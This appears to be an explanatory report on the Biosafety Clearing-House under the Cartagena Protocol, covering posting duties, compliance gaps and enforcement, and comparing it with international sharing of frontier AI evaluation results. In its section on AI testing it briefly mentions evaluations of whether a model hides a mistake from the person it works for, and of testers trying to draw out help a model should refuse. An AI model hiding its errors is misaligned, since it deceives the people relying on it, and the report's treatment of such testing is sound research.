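# Lessons from biosafety clearing-houses for international sharing of AI evaluation results

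## What is a biosafety clearing-house, and why compare it with AI testing?

The Biosafety Clearing-House is a website where governments post their laws, decisions and risk assessments on genetically modified organisms so that other governments can look them up. It is part of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving such organisms across borders, which countries adopted in Montreal in January 2000. The treaty's secretariat, in its introduction to the Biosafety Clearing-House (2021), calls the site a "central information marketplace". Anyone can search it for free, and it is available in the six official languages of the United Nations.

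The term "clearing-house" comes from banking, where member banks exchanged cheques and bills at a clearing-house so that they had to settle only the net balances in cash. It now covers any agency that connects people who need goods, services or information with people who have them, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *What is a Clearing House Mechanism*.

Biosafety clearing-houses are worth comparing with AI testing because the two fields share a practical problem. A country that receives a modified seed usually knows less about it than the company that developed it and the government that first approved it. Likewise, a country whose people use an advanced AI model usually knows less about it than the company that trained it and the government of the country where that company works. Governments have worked on the seed problem for more than twenty years, with binding rules, a shared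 database and some money for poorer countries, but they have only recently begun to work on the AI problem.

### The 1992 Convention and its bargain

The Cartagena Protocol grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro on 5 June 1992 and entered into force on 29 December 1993. The convention's *Article 1. Objectives* sets three aims: to conserve the variety of life, to use it without exhausting it, and to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. A genetic resource is material from a plant, animal or microbe whose genes have actual or potential value, such as a disease-resistant wild relative of wheat.

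The Convention has 196 Parties, meaning states (and the European Union) that are legally bound by it, according to Carbon Brief's *Interactive* (2026). The United States is a notable exception, with only observer status. *Ethical, legal, and social issues in the Earth BioGenome Project* notes that American researchers who work in a member country or use samples from one are still subject to that country's relevant laws.

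Benefit-sharing is the least obvious of the aims, and it came from a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Before 1992 the prevailing idea was that crop varieties belonged to everybody, and a 1983 international agreement described plant genetic resources as "the common heritage of mankind". Under that principle a breeder could in theory collect seed in one country, develop a profitable variety from it in another, and owe the first country nothing. Meanwhile, patents on biotechnology were spreading, which restricted the use of products developed from this free seed. According to Munoz Tellez's *30 Years supporting advancing multilateral rules for the fair and equitable sharing*, a history written for the South Centre, an organisation that advises developing countries, those countries supported conservation as a common goal in the negotiations but also wanted incentives to conserve and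 a fairer division of the money that biotechnology would make.

They had some leverage, because most of the world's biodiversity lay in their territory. The Convention affirmed that each state has sovereign rights over the genetic resources within its borders and can set the rules for access to them. *Farmers' Rights and Digital Sequence Information* (Wynberg, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting exchange, which an earlier writer had named the "Grand Bargain". Countries rich in genetic resources would make them easier to access. Users, mostly companies and laboratories in industrialised countries, would ask permission first and give something back, such as money or technology.

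Some people who sympathise with poorer countries dislike this arrangement. Wynberg and colleagues argue that farmers had always improved crops by exchanging seed freely, and that the Convention let states as well as companies restrict access to what had been common property. They prefer a pooled system, like the one a separate 2001 treaty set up for 64 important food and forage crops. They do not dispute that providers deserve a return, but they object to arranging it through contracts between one provider and one user.

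### Two protocols and three clearing-houses

A protocol is a further treaty attached to the Convention, and only the Convention's Parties can join it. The Cartagena Protocol deals with the risks of biotechnology, while the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in Japan on 29 October 2010, deals with its benefits and turns the 1992 bargain into more detailed obligations. The Nagoya Protocol took six years to negotiate, according to the secretariat's introduction to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010). Its central rule is that anyone who wants to do research and development on a country's genetic resources needs that country's prior informed consent, unless the country decides otherwise, and must share the benefits on terms both sides have agreed.

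The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, also from 2010, has a confusing name. It covers liability for damage from modified organisms and has no clearing-house of its own. In *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity*, Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025) count it as one of three protocols.

The two main protocols have wide membership. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) had 173 entries on 6 July 2026, and the Convention's *Parties to the Nagoya Protocol* has 143. The newest of these is Armenia, which became a Party in September 2026.

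The Convention and these two protocols each have a clearing-house:

| Clearing-house | Where it comes from | What it is for | Must Parties post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing-house mechanism | Convention, Article 18(3) | Scientific and technical cooperation on any biodiversity subject | No |
| Biosafety Clearing-House | Cartagena Protocol, Article 20 | Laws, decisions and risk assessments on modified organisms | Yes, in listed categories |
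| Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House | Nagoya Protocol, Article 14 | Rules on access to genetic resources, and the permits countries issue | Yes, in listed categories |

The last column matters most for a comparison with AI. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Relationship between the three Clearing-Houses of the Convention* (2021) explains that Parties to the Cartagena and Nagoya Protocols have a legal duty to supply particular kinds of information, while Parties to the Convention have no such duty towards its general clearing-house. The same family of treaties therefore contains one voluntary exchange and two compulsory ones. Users reach all three with a single account, and in 2018 the Parties endorsed joint rules to keep the platforms consistent.

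These treaties are still in use. The Parties to the Convention and to both protocols met in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly fifty decisions, including one on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). It is less certain whether the treaties still shape biotechnology. Tsioumani and Rabitz studied the Parties' 2022 and 2024 decisions on genetic sequence data, risk assessment and synthetic biology. They found vaguer language and weaker procedures than in the years up to 2010, and concluded that the Convention was losing relevance as the technology advanced. Their study predates the Yerevan meeting, but it is still a caution for anyone who would copy the system for AI, because the strict duties in the table date from an earlier and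 more ambitious period of treaty-making.

### Why an importer wants another country's risk assessment

The Cartagena Protocol uses the term "living modified organism" rather than "genetically modified organism". The Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), an unofficial copy of the treaty, gives the full definition. The organism must be alive, meaning that it can transfer or replicate genetic material, and this includes viruses and sterile organisms. It must also contain a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology, which means either laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA or RNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. In either case, the method must overcome natural barriers to reproduction and must not be one used in traditional breeding.

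A maize seed counts as a living modified organism if a laboratory has inserted a bacterial gene into it, but not if a breeder produced it by ordinary crossing, even if the variety is new. Flour from modified maize does not count either, because it cannot reproduce.

Suppose a company wants to sell the modified maize seed to farmers in a country that has never received it. Before the first shipment, the exporting country must notify the importing government in writing, or require the exporter to do so. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Under the full procedure, it has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Its silence does not count as consent. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. The government may act to avoid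 possible harm even if the science is uncertain.

This gives the importing country considerable power on paper, but using it takes expertise. Somebody has to judge whether the new gene could spread to wild plants, whether the crop harms insects other than pests, and whether the field trials were sound. The treaty's preamble refers to the "limited capabilities of many countries, particularly developing countries" to cope with such risks. It would also be wasteful for more than a hundred governments to assess the same seed from scratch. Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, then Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity, explained in its press release *New and improved Biosafety Clearing-House platform now available online* (2021) that Parties make their own decisions but must share them and the associated risk assessments "so other countries can also take informed decisions".

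The maize example shows the limits of a borrowed assessment. Wild relatives of maize grow in Mexico, where farmers first domesticated the crop. An assessment from a country without such plants may be excellent on toxicity to insects but of little use for judging whether the inserted gene will spread to wild plants. Reading it would save Mexican officials work, but they would still have to assess the risk of spread themselves. The Protocol allows for this by leaving the decision with the importing state, and it singles out countries that are centres of origin for crops as having special needs.

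### Who tests AI models, and who wants the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for instance by asking it to break into a practice computer network and recording how far it gets. Others examine how it behaves, such as whether it hides a mistake from the person it is working for. Others check its safeguards, with testers trying to persuade it to give help that it should refuse. Evaluations can take place before or after a model's release, and the timing affects how willing the developer is to let others see the results.

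An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to doing so. If a hospital's AI tool recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, that near miss counts as an incident. The definition is imprecise. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, lists questions that governments would have to settle before they could report incidents to each other, including how much financial or physical damage is enough and what it means for an AI system to "cause" an event. The Cartagena Protocol's negotiators faced a similar task when they defined a modified organism, although they had a physical object to describe.

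Information about frontier models comes from a few sources. Developers test their own models and have the fullest access to them. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, do some of the same testing from outside. Britain and the United States set up early ones, and in 2025 renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Independent testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, usually depend on developers for any access beyond what the public has. Information about incidents is more scattered, since the hospital in the example above may know about the near miss before the developer does.

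In early 2025, Thurnherr described an imbalance between governments. The British and American institutes work in the same jurisdictions as frontier companies, so they learn things that other institutes cannot easily find out. The British institute also produces a lot of its own material, such as test methods and standards. Thurnherr thought the advantage might not last, but treated it as the starting point for any sharing between countries.

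Other governments want this information for ordinary reasons. A health ministry may be deciding whether doctors can rely on a model, or a central bank may worry that a new model makes fraud easier. Many governments have no institute of their own, and existing institutes may lack the staff or access to repeat the tests. Thurnherr adds reasons why the countries that hold the information might share it. If institutes agree on methods, companies do not face different demands in each country and have less to gain by moving to wherever standards are weakest. Institutes can also divide up the research, which helps even the British and American ones because their own capacity is limited.

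### Where the two cases meet and part

In both fields, a few technologically advanced countries hold information about risk that many other countries need. The government that first approves a modified seed corresponds roughly to the institute that first tests a model, and the country that imports the seed corresponds roughly to the country where people use the model. No published work seems to develop this comparison in full, so any lesson for AI from the biosafety record is an inference.

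AI testing differs considerably from biosafety. A government can stop seeds at a port, but people can use an AI model over the internet or download a copy. A developer can also change a model within weeks, and test results depend on the version tested and on the testers' tools and effort. The Cartagena Protocol imposes legal duties on its Parties, while the AI institutes that formed an international network in 2024 committed only to sharing "as appropriate". Biosafety regulators mostly use secrecy to protect commercial information, but Thurnherr warns that leaked details of AI test methods could help malicious people draw dangerous abilities out of a model. AI companies can also withhold information from an institute that has no power to compel them. Developing countries came to the 1992 negotiations with genetic resources that industrialised countries wanted, and it is not obvious what they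 could offer in a bargain over AI.

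## How does the Biosafety Clearing-House work?

Most of what a government must post on the Biosafety Clearing-House comes from work it has already done domestically. When it approves a crop, refuses a shipment or passes a biosafety law, it must tell the other Parties through the website. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) sets out these duties, some of which have deadlines.

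| What happens | What the government must post | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It decides on a first import of an organism for release, such as seed (Article 10) | The decision, with reasons unless it consents without conditions | 270 days from receiving the notice |
| It approves an organism for food, feed or processing that may cross a border (Article 11) | The decision, details of the organism and a risk assessment | 15 days from the decision |
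| It changes an import decision because of new evidence (Article 12) | The change and the reasons | 30 days |
| It learns of a release that may cross a border and do significant harm (Article 17) | A notice with the details | As soon as it knows |
| It has a case of illegal movement (Article 25) | Information about the case | None |
| It carries on its ordinary regulatory work (Article 20) | Laws, final decisions, summaries of risk assessments, national reports | None in the article |

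### The duties, article by article

Articles 7 to 10 set out the prior-consent procedure for a first shipment of seed or any other living modified organism intended for release into the environment. The importing government needs to know what is being shipped to decide whether to refuse it, so an annex lists fifteen things that the exporter's notice must contain. They include the genetic change and the technique used, an existing risk assessment, and the outcome of any notices the exporter has sent to other states. If the exporting country has banned the organism, the notice must give the reasons. The exporting country must also have a law requiring exporters to provide accurate information.

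The procedure does not cover organisms in transit, organisms bound for a laboratory that meets the importing country's standards, or human medicines addressed by other international agreements. An importing government may also let a shipment go ahead without its written consent after 90 days, or use the clearing-house to announce in advance which organisms it exempts.

Article 11 covers grain and other organisms intended for food, animal feed or processing. A government that approves one of these for domestic use has fifteen days to inform all the other Parties through the clearing-house, though field trials are exempt. Unlike with seed, the exporter does not have to notify each importing government before shipping, so an official who never checks the site may not learn that a new maize is on the market. Governments without access to the site can ask for written copies. A developing country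 with no import law of its own can declare on the site that it will decide on imports after a risk assessment, within 270 days.

Article 17 is the part of the treaty closest to incident reporting. A government that learns of a release under its jurisdiction must notify the clearing-house and the states it may affect, including states outside the treaty, and must consult the affected states immediately. The notice should describe the organism, the estimated quantity, the circumstances, the possible harm and ways to manage it, and name someone to contact. The duty applies only if the organism may cross a border and is likely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity. The government where the release happened judges this first, so a neighbouring state might never hear of a release that government considered harmless.

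Article 25 covers shipments that break a country's own biosafety rules. The affected country can ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the organisms at its own expense. Each Party must post information about cases that concern it, but the article does not specify what to include.

Article 20 sets up the clearing-house and adds a general list of what Parties must supply. When the Parties moved the platform from a pilot to full operation in 2004, they divided all these duties into seventeen categories in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Information-sharing and the Biosafety Clearing-House (Article 20)*. The categories include emergency contacts and decisions on transit. Article 20 requires only summaries of risk assessments, but Article 11 requires a risk assessment report for food and feed crops.

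Article 21 lets a company mark parts of its notice as confidential, but the company has to justify this if the importing government asks. If the government disagrees, it must consult the company and offer an internal review before it discloses anything. The company's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment and any emergency plans do not count as confidential. If the company withdraws its notice, the government must still respect its commercial secrets. Under the 2004 rules, confidential data never go on the platform, and governments exchange them directly when needed.

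### Focal points, forms and codes

Several offices in each country share the work. The national focal point for the Protocol deals with the secretariat, and one or more competent national authorities handle administration, including decisions on imports. A focal point for the clearing-house controls what the country publishes there. This person can register other officials as authorised users, who may draft records but not publish them. The UN Environment Programme's training manual, *Practice Exercises on Submitting National Records to the BCH Central Portal* (2023), shows that the online form has a "Publish" button for the focal point and a "Request publish" button for authorised users. Officials with poor internet access can email or fax a signed form to the secretariat. According to the manual, sending the form by post may be too slow to meet the fifteen-day rule.

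Governments file each type of record on a standard form with fixed fields, called a common format. The platform had twenty common formats in 2020, besides those for national reports, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report on the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2020). Some are for national records, such as laws, decisions and risk assessments. Others are for reference records, which describe things that many countries may need to look up, such as a modified organism, an inserted gene or a detection laboratory. The forms use a fixed vocabulary that the secretariat can translate into the six UN languages, so an official can search in Spanish for a record filed in French. However, the attached documents may exist only in the original language.

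The forms help only if people use the right one. On the old platform, any user could publish through a general form called "Submissions", and some governments filed decisions on modified organisms there, where a search of the decisions would not have found them. On the new platform, the secretariat reserved that form for itself.

Each organism can also have a unique identifier, a code that follows guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Parties chose in 2004 to use existing codes where they could. The platform generates a small image for each organism with its trade name, identifier and a barcode or QR code, and exporters can put this image on trade documents. Some organisms still lacked a code in 2020, and the secretariat was working with developers to assign provisional ones, including for animals and microbes. The OECD was still collecting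 opinions on codes for transgenic animals in late 2024, according to the secretariat's forum *BCH Developments*.

Governments can keep records in their own databases if these connect to the central site. Under the 2004 rules, outside organisations can also host information the Protocol requires, but the government concerned must confirm the arrangement in writing. The host must keep the data openly available 24 hours a day, and if it stops hosting, it must hand all the data over to the secretariat.

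The clearing-house also has links with the OECD's product database, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) platform on modified foods, the European database EUginius, and a database on the trade status of crops from the industry association CropLife International. These databases do not yet classify organisms in the same way. In December 2025 the expert committee that advises the secretariat recommended more work to align the trait categories that the clearing-house, the FAO and the OECD use. It also saw a need for the FAO and the clearing-house to coordinate when a new organism appears, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Informal Advisory Committee on the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2025).

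### Who checks a record, and what nobody checks

The online form automatically flags any empty mandatory fields. The clearing-house focal point then verifies the record and publishes it. For a country's own decisions and risk assessments, this is the only human approval before publication, and it comes from the same government that made the decision.

The secretariat reviews other kinds of records before publication, including those on organisms, genes and training activities. It also reminds governments about gaps in their national records, such as a decision posted without a risk assessment. The Compliance Committee, which oversees how Parties meet their obligations, periodically compares a country's postings with its national report. If the two conflict or something is missing, the committee asks the secretariat to contact the government, or the committee's chair writes to it directly.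 According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, this work has improved the records, especially on risk assessments.

None of these people has the job of judging whether a risk assessment is scientifically sound. The joint rules for the three clearing-houses, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Knowledge management under the Convention and its Protocols* (2018), make whoever shares the information responsible for its accuracy. Critical studies can partly make up for this, because the platform has a separate form for risk assessments from outside the regulatory process, but readers have to find both the original assessment and the critical study and decide between them. The checks on completeness are also limited, because the committee would struggle to notice a decision that a government neither posts nor mentions in its national report.

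Keeping old records current has been a persistent weakness. According to the forms on the old platform, users had to reconfirm a record after a year or it would be marked "Not Confirmed", but that feature never worked. In the 2023 manual, the person filing a record chooses whether the information needs confirming after two years. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Operation and activities of the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2024), the Parties asked each other to check that their records were up to date and that links to documents still worked. More than a year later the advisory committee was still recommending automatic detection of broken links and missing information.

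### One maize in two countries

If Brazil approves an insect-resistant maize for farmers to grow and mills to process, it has fifteen days to post the decision on the Clearing-House, because other countries may buy the grain.

An official at the Brazilian regulator, who is an authorised user, searches the platform for the organism's code. If the maize is new to the platform, the official creates a record of the organism, and the secretariat reviews it. The official then fills in the decision form, which requires the responsible authority, a title, a date and the type of decision. A separate risk assessment form requires the name of the organism, the scope of the assessment, and the report or a summary, as a file or link.

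The rest of the risk assessment form follows the method in the treaty's third annex. It has boxes for the harm the maize might do, how likely and serious that harm would be, the overall risk, whether that risk is acceptable or manageable, and the environments the assessors considered. The manual does not mark any of these boxes as mandatory, so the official can leave them empty if the report is attached. Brazil's clearing-house focal point then reads and publishes the drafts.

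Months later, Kenya receives notice that a company wants to sell the seed there. The notice includes a risk assessment, but it comes from the side that wants the sale. A Kenyan official can use the code to find what Brazil and other governments decided about the same maize, including whether any refused it or set conditions. The official can then check the exporter's account of how other states responded against those decisions.

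As in the Mexican case, the Kenyan official then has to work out which parts of the borrowed assessment apply locally. The description of the inserted gene and the laboratory results showing which insects it kills should still apply, but estimates of harm in the field may not. If Brazil left the box on environments empty, the official has to search the attached report, which may be in Portuguese. The official must ask the company or the Brazilian regulator for any data the company kept confidential.

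Once Kenya decides, it has to post its decision and a summary of its risk assessment, which other countries can then use. But if Brazil later revises its records, Kenya may not find out. In May 2023 the advisory committee recommended that the platform alert users when someone edits or deletes a record that their own records link to (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Report of the Informal Advisory Committee on the Biosafety Clearing-House*, 2023).

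### What upkeep has cost

The clearing-house is a modest database. In October 2020 it held 20,475 records. Of these, 7,201 were national records, including 2,474 risk assessments and 2,551 decisions and other communications. Even so, moving it to a new platform took about five years.

The Parties asked the secretariat to carry out the move in 2016. That year, the clearing-house lost its only dedicated officer in an internal review. The secretariat had other empty posts and its IT staff had competing priorities, so it did only limited preparatory work in 2017 and 2018. The advisory committee's June 2018 meeting did not take place because there was too little progress to discuss. Later that year, the Parties repeated their request and told the secretariat to set aside staff and money for the platform.

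In July 2019 the secretariat published a timetable for moving the Biosafety Clearing-House to a new platform by June 2020. The timetable relied on IT officers working on the move two days a week, with help from consultants. Instead, one IT officer had to work on it nearly full time, and the consultant, funded by a Global Environment Facility (GEF) project, did not start until September 2020. By then the secretariat had finished about 70 per cent of the common formats but had not begun to move the online discussion forums. The Convention on Biological Diversity also attributed the delay to lost institutional memory and the extra work of making the site consistent with the two other clearing-houses. The new platform went live on 29 November 2021.

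The secretariat did not move all of the old content. Nearly half of the 20,475 records came from Bibliosafety, a bibliography of scientific publications run by an outside research centre. The centre stopped maintaining it, and the secretariat decided not to transfer its 9,496 entries. The 2004 rule about handing over data did not cover them, because it applied only to information that the Protocol requires. The secretariat also dropped a form for reporting on the work of experts whom governments had borrowed from an international roster. Users had published two such reports in about twenty years.

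A new platform also creates work for everyone connected to it. The old help pages were mostly screenshots, so they became obsolete. Some countries had used tools called Hermes and Ajax to build national websites that displayed their own records from the clearing-house. In 2023 the advisory committee recommended phasing out Hermes. The secretariat has since developed a replacement template, and the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* (2026) presented it to the Parties for their October 2026 meeting.

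Staffing and funding have been uncertain since the launch. The clearing-house's programme officer left in May 2023 and returned more than a year later. The GEF project that paid for the consultant and much of the training has closed. In 2024 the Parties urged donors to fund a continuation of the project. At the same meeting, they asked the secretariat to keep maintaining the site, translate new pages into six languages and build the template for national websites.

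## Do governments post what they must?

Many governments do not post everything they must. In April 2024 the treaty's secretariat compared governments' national reports with what they had posted on the Biosafety Clearing-House, and in several categories most of them had posted nothing. Accidents were the worst category. The site held no notice of a modified organism crossing a border unintentionally, although 15 Parties reported that they had become aware of one entering their territory.

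The comparison appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024). The Compliance Committee had agreed on this kind of check in October 2011. It is possible because governments give figures in their national reports, such as how many import decisions they have taken and how many illegal shipments they know of. The secretariat took the reports that 145 Parties had filed on the site by 6 March 2024 and looked for matching records from the period each report covered, or from any date for laws. It did much of this by hand because it had not finished building the statistical tools for the new platform.

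| What Parties reported | Parties reporting it | Posted nothing | Posted some | Posted as many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving imports for release into the environment, such as seed | 21 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Decisions on organisms for food, feed or processing | 33 | 19 | 2 | 12 |
| Decisions banning an import or use | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases that led, or may have led, to an accidental border crossing | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
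| Illegal movements across a border | 28 | 23 | 3 | 2 |

These counts can be wrong in both directions. A government that left a decision out of both its report and the clearing-house would look consistent, while one that posted a decision under the wrong heading would look as if it had posted nothing.

### Decisions on seed and food

Eswatini was the only Party whose seed records matched its report. It had imported one organism, an insect-resistant cotton, and posted one decision. Mexico reported 86 release permits (29 for experiments, 44 for pilot programmes and 13 for commercial use), but the secretariat found one matching decision. Colombia, Nigeria, Paraguay and South Africa each reported ten or more approvals but had no matching decisions.

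These gaps matter to the next country that receives an application. Vietnam reported certifying five kinds of modified maize, but an official elsewhere who searched for import decisions on that maize would not have found Vietnam's. The missing bans are arguably a greater loss, since an importing government would particularly want to know that another country had refused an organism and why.

Governments did better on food and feed. Eleven of the 33 Parties had posted as many decisions as they reported, and Cuba had posted more. The European Union, which takes these decisions for all its members, was one of the eleven. China reported approving 52 modified crops for use as processing materials but had posted none of those decisions. Japan and Vietnam each reported ten or more decisions and had also posted none.

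The secretariat may also have counted too many matches. During the reporting period, the online form did not require officials to say whether a decision concerned domestic use or imports. The fifteen-day rule covers decisions on domestic use, so some of the records it counted may have been import permits. The secretariat has since changed the form so that officials have to choose.

### Accidents and illegal shipments

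Seven Parties reported that releases under their jurisdiction had led, or might have led, to an accidental border crossing. Three said they had always notified the affected states and the clearing-house, one said it had done so in some cases, and three said they had not. The clearing-house held no such record from any of the seven, including the three that said they had always notified it.

Article 17 puts the duty to post on the government where the release happened, so the 15 Parties that became aware of an accidental arrival were not at fault. Some of the organisms may have come from countries outside the treaty, such as the United States, which have no duty to post. But the treaty's negotiators wrote the article for accidental arrivals like these, and the site held no notice of any of them.

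Governments posted a few more records of illegal movements. Of the 28 Parties that knew of cases, New Zealand and the Republic of Korea had posted all of theirs, and Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had posted some.

In 2017 several European authorities discovered that garden petunias on sale in their countries were genetically modified, which traders had not realised. Germany and the Netherlands posted records about the petunias, while Denmark, Estonia, Italy and Slovakia described the episode in their national reports but posted no records of it. New Zealand found that its shops had also sold modified petunias. It investigated, destroyed packaged seed of one variety and posted its cases.

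Some of the unposted cases involved food crops. In March 2019 Costa Rica learned that somebody had brought in maize modified to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. Officials used laboratory tests to find the fields, destroyed the plants and held workshops for farmers, but could not find out where the maize came from. Neighbouring countries might well have wanted to know. Georgia recorded five illegal imports of maize and beans between 2014 and 2018, and destroyed them or sent them back. Neither government explained why it had not posted these cases.

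### Laws

The secretariat found that governments had posted more of their biosafety laws than at the time of a similar check in 2018, though it gave no totals. Several records still had no accessible text, because the link was dead or led to another website where the reader had to search again. Some governments cited laws in their reports that they had not posted on the clearing-house. Others said they had full or partial measures but had posted no laws, or only a summary of their system or a draft framework written with UN help in the early 2000s.

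A missing law is easier to follow up on than a missing accident notice, because the law stays in force and someone can ask for it again. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists seven Parties that, by June 2026, still reported partial measures without having posted them: Bahrain, the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon, Paraguay, the Solomon Islands and Turkmenistan. Mauritania had posted its biosafety law after the secretariat wrote to it.

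### Why the records are missing

Some of the seed decisions are probably on the site but misfiled. If an official does not tick the form's box for decisions on imports for release into the environment, a search for that type of decision misses the record. In at least one case, officials had filed their approvals of limited releases under "any other decisions". Japan and New Zealand both wrote that they had submitted to the clearing-house the approvals the secretariat could not find. The Convention on Biological Diversity did not estimate how many of the 18 Parties had made such mistakes, and concluded that some decisions seemed to be missing from the site altogether.

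Governments also counted different things. The reporting question was about decisions on requests to import an organism for release, but some Parties may have included permits for organisms that were already in the country. Pakistan's answer covered imports for laboratory work, which can be exempt from the full consent procedure. Indonesia reported nine approvals, but seven were for vaccines or animal medicines, and the other two, for seeds, were still waiting for a release permit. Field trials, however, count as releases unless officials keep the organism contained, as the Parties reminded each other in 2018. Malawi and Kenya both reported imports for trials, and neither had a matching decision on the clearing-house site.

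So the figure of 18 out of 21 probably overstates how many governments did not share their seed decisions. The figure for illegal movements is harder to discount, because governments had counted these cases themselves and most of the governments that posted nothing gave no reason.

Denmark and Estonia's reason was that neither the petunias nor some modified aquarium fish, which shops had also sold illegally, were likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. That is a reasonable defence under Article 17, which has a harm threshold. The question about accidental releases in national reports doesn't mention harm, so a government could truthfully report a release there and have no duty to post it. If every release had been harmless, an empty list would be correct.

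This defence does not excuse a government from posting an illegal shipment of petunias, because Article 25, on illegal movements, has no harm threshold. It also does not fit all the accidents. One Party reported an illegal release of modified maize near a border across which people trade informally, which is a much more plausible route for a modified gene to spread than a pot of petunias. The three governments that said they had always notified the clearing-house evidently thought their cases qualified.

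Some European governments had used another channel. One Party said it had notified the affected states through EU procedures and had sent nothing to the clearing-house. Slovakia told the public and the European Commission about the petunias, and relied on the Commission to inform other member states. This was probably adequate for Slovakia's EU neighbours, but it did not inform any country outside the Union that was buying the same plants.

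The Compliance Committee discussed other causes at its meeting a few weeks after the review. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2024), members gave examples including staff shortages, poor coordination between ministries, officials who did not know what they had to post, sensitive information, and pressure from stakeholders not to publish. The committee did not link these examples to particular countries or cases.

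Staff shortages are common. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, a running tally of the fifth national reports, showed in late November 2026 that 136 of 149 reporting Parties had qualified biosafety staff, but 84 of the 136 said they had too few. Shortages are much more common in some regions than in others. But shortages cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly all the Western governments in the tally said they had enough staff. In 2024, Belgium, Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom were all on the list of Parties that knew of illegal movements and had posted none.

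It probably matters more that governments face few consequences for not posting. The 2024 review could not test this, but the Compliance Committee's actions before and after the review give some indication.

### What the Compliance Committee can do

The committee mainly exists to help governments. If a government does not answer the usual letters, the committee's chair writes to its ministry of foreign affairs. The strongest step the committee has taken in recent years is to recommend that the Parties formally caution the government at their next meeting. It did this in 2016 and 2018 for governments that had repeatedly failed to file national reports, and concluded that the cautions had led them to file.

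The committee tried the same approach in 2024. That May, seven Parties had filed neither their third nor their fourth national reports, and the committee recommended cautioning any that had still not filed by the Parties' meeting in October. According to the compliance decision from that meeting, the Parties cautioned only Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea (Convention on Biological Diversity). Nauru, Qatar, Seychelles and Syria had presumably filed in time. Belize and Libya then accepted GEF money to prepare their reports, and by June 2026 both had filed their fourth and fifth.

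Papua New Guinea has still not filed any of the last three reports, despite years of letters and a formal caution. Shortly before the June 2026 meeting, it told the secretariat that it planned to submit its fifth report that year but was facing difficulties. The committee could only recommend that the Parties express "grave concern" and ask the committee to consider what further measures were possible.

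The committee uses a slower procedure for governments with no biosafety law. It asks them for an action plan with dates, and in June 2026 it was following 18 of these plans. Since 2024 it has also held informal online meetings with some of these governments, each led by a committee member from the same region. The committee has found the meetings more useful than letters alone because they put it in touch with the officials who do the work. Those officials can draft a law, but they cannot make a parliament pass it. Some governments told the committee that they lacked political will, and the Convention on Biological Diversity acknowledged in 2026 that progress on legislation had been limited. Six governments had ignored repeated requests for a plan. The committee decided it had no other way to ask them in writing and would invite them to an online meeting instead.

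All of the committee's individual cases in 2024 and 2026 concerned governments that had not filed a national report or had not adopted biosafety laws. It opened no cases over a missing accident notice or an unposted decision. After the 2024 review, it asked the secretariat to raise the inconsistencies in its regular contacts with governments and to pay particular attention to unposted laws. It recommended only that the Parties urge each other to post notices of accidents and illegal shipments.

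### Reporting rates and contact points

Governments have improved most at filing national reports. Shortly before the deadline of 28 February 2026, the secretariat sent them a reminder, *Upcoming deadline to submit the fifth national report*. In it, Jafry wrote that only 24 had filed and that late reports would not count in the coming review of the Protocol. By the deadline, 119 had filed, or 69 per cent of Parties. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026) gave a higher figure of 129 in March, but the committee used 119 in June. The total had reached 135 by then, or 78 per cent, and the clearing-house listed 149 in late November, about 86 per cent.

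The committee called the number of reports filed on time a considerable improvement. Several things may have contributed. The GEF paid for a project to help eligible countries prepare their reports, and the UN Environment Programme worked with the GEF and the secretariat to run regional workshops on drafting them. Governments also had a fixed date and knew that the secretariat would contact anyone who missed it. Some governments, particularly those with few staff, still found it hard to prepare reports under the Convention and its protocols for the same date.

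Contact details improved too. By June 2026 every Party had named a focal point for the clearing-house except Afghanistan and Myanmar, with which the secretariat could not communicate. Thirteen Parties had still not named a competent national authority. Twenty-five, including Brazil, Romania and Tanzania, had not published a contact point for accident notices under Article 17, so a neighbour could not use the clearing-house to find out whom to contact in those countries about an escaped organism.

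### Accident notices since 2024

The fifth national reports let the committee check whether governments had begun to post accidents and illegal shipments after the 2024 review. In June 2026 the committee noted that information on these incidents in the new reports "has not been shared through the Clearing-House in numerous instances". It gave no number, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. But the new platform, with its better forms and training, had been running for more than four years by then, so confusion over the old forms is less likely to have been the main cause.

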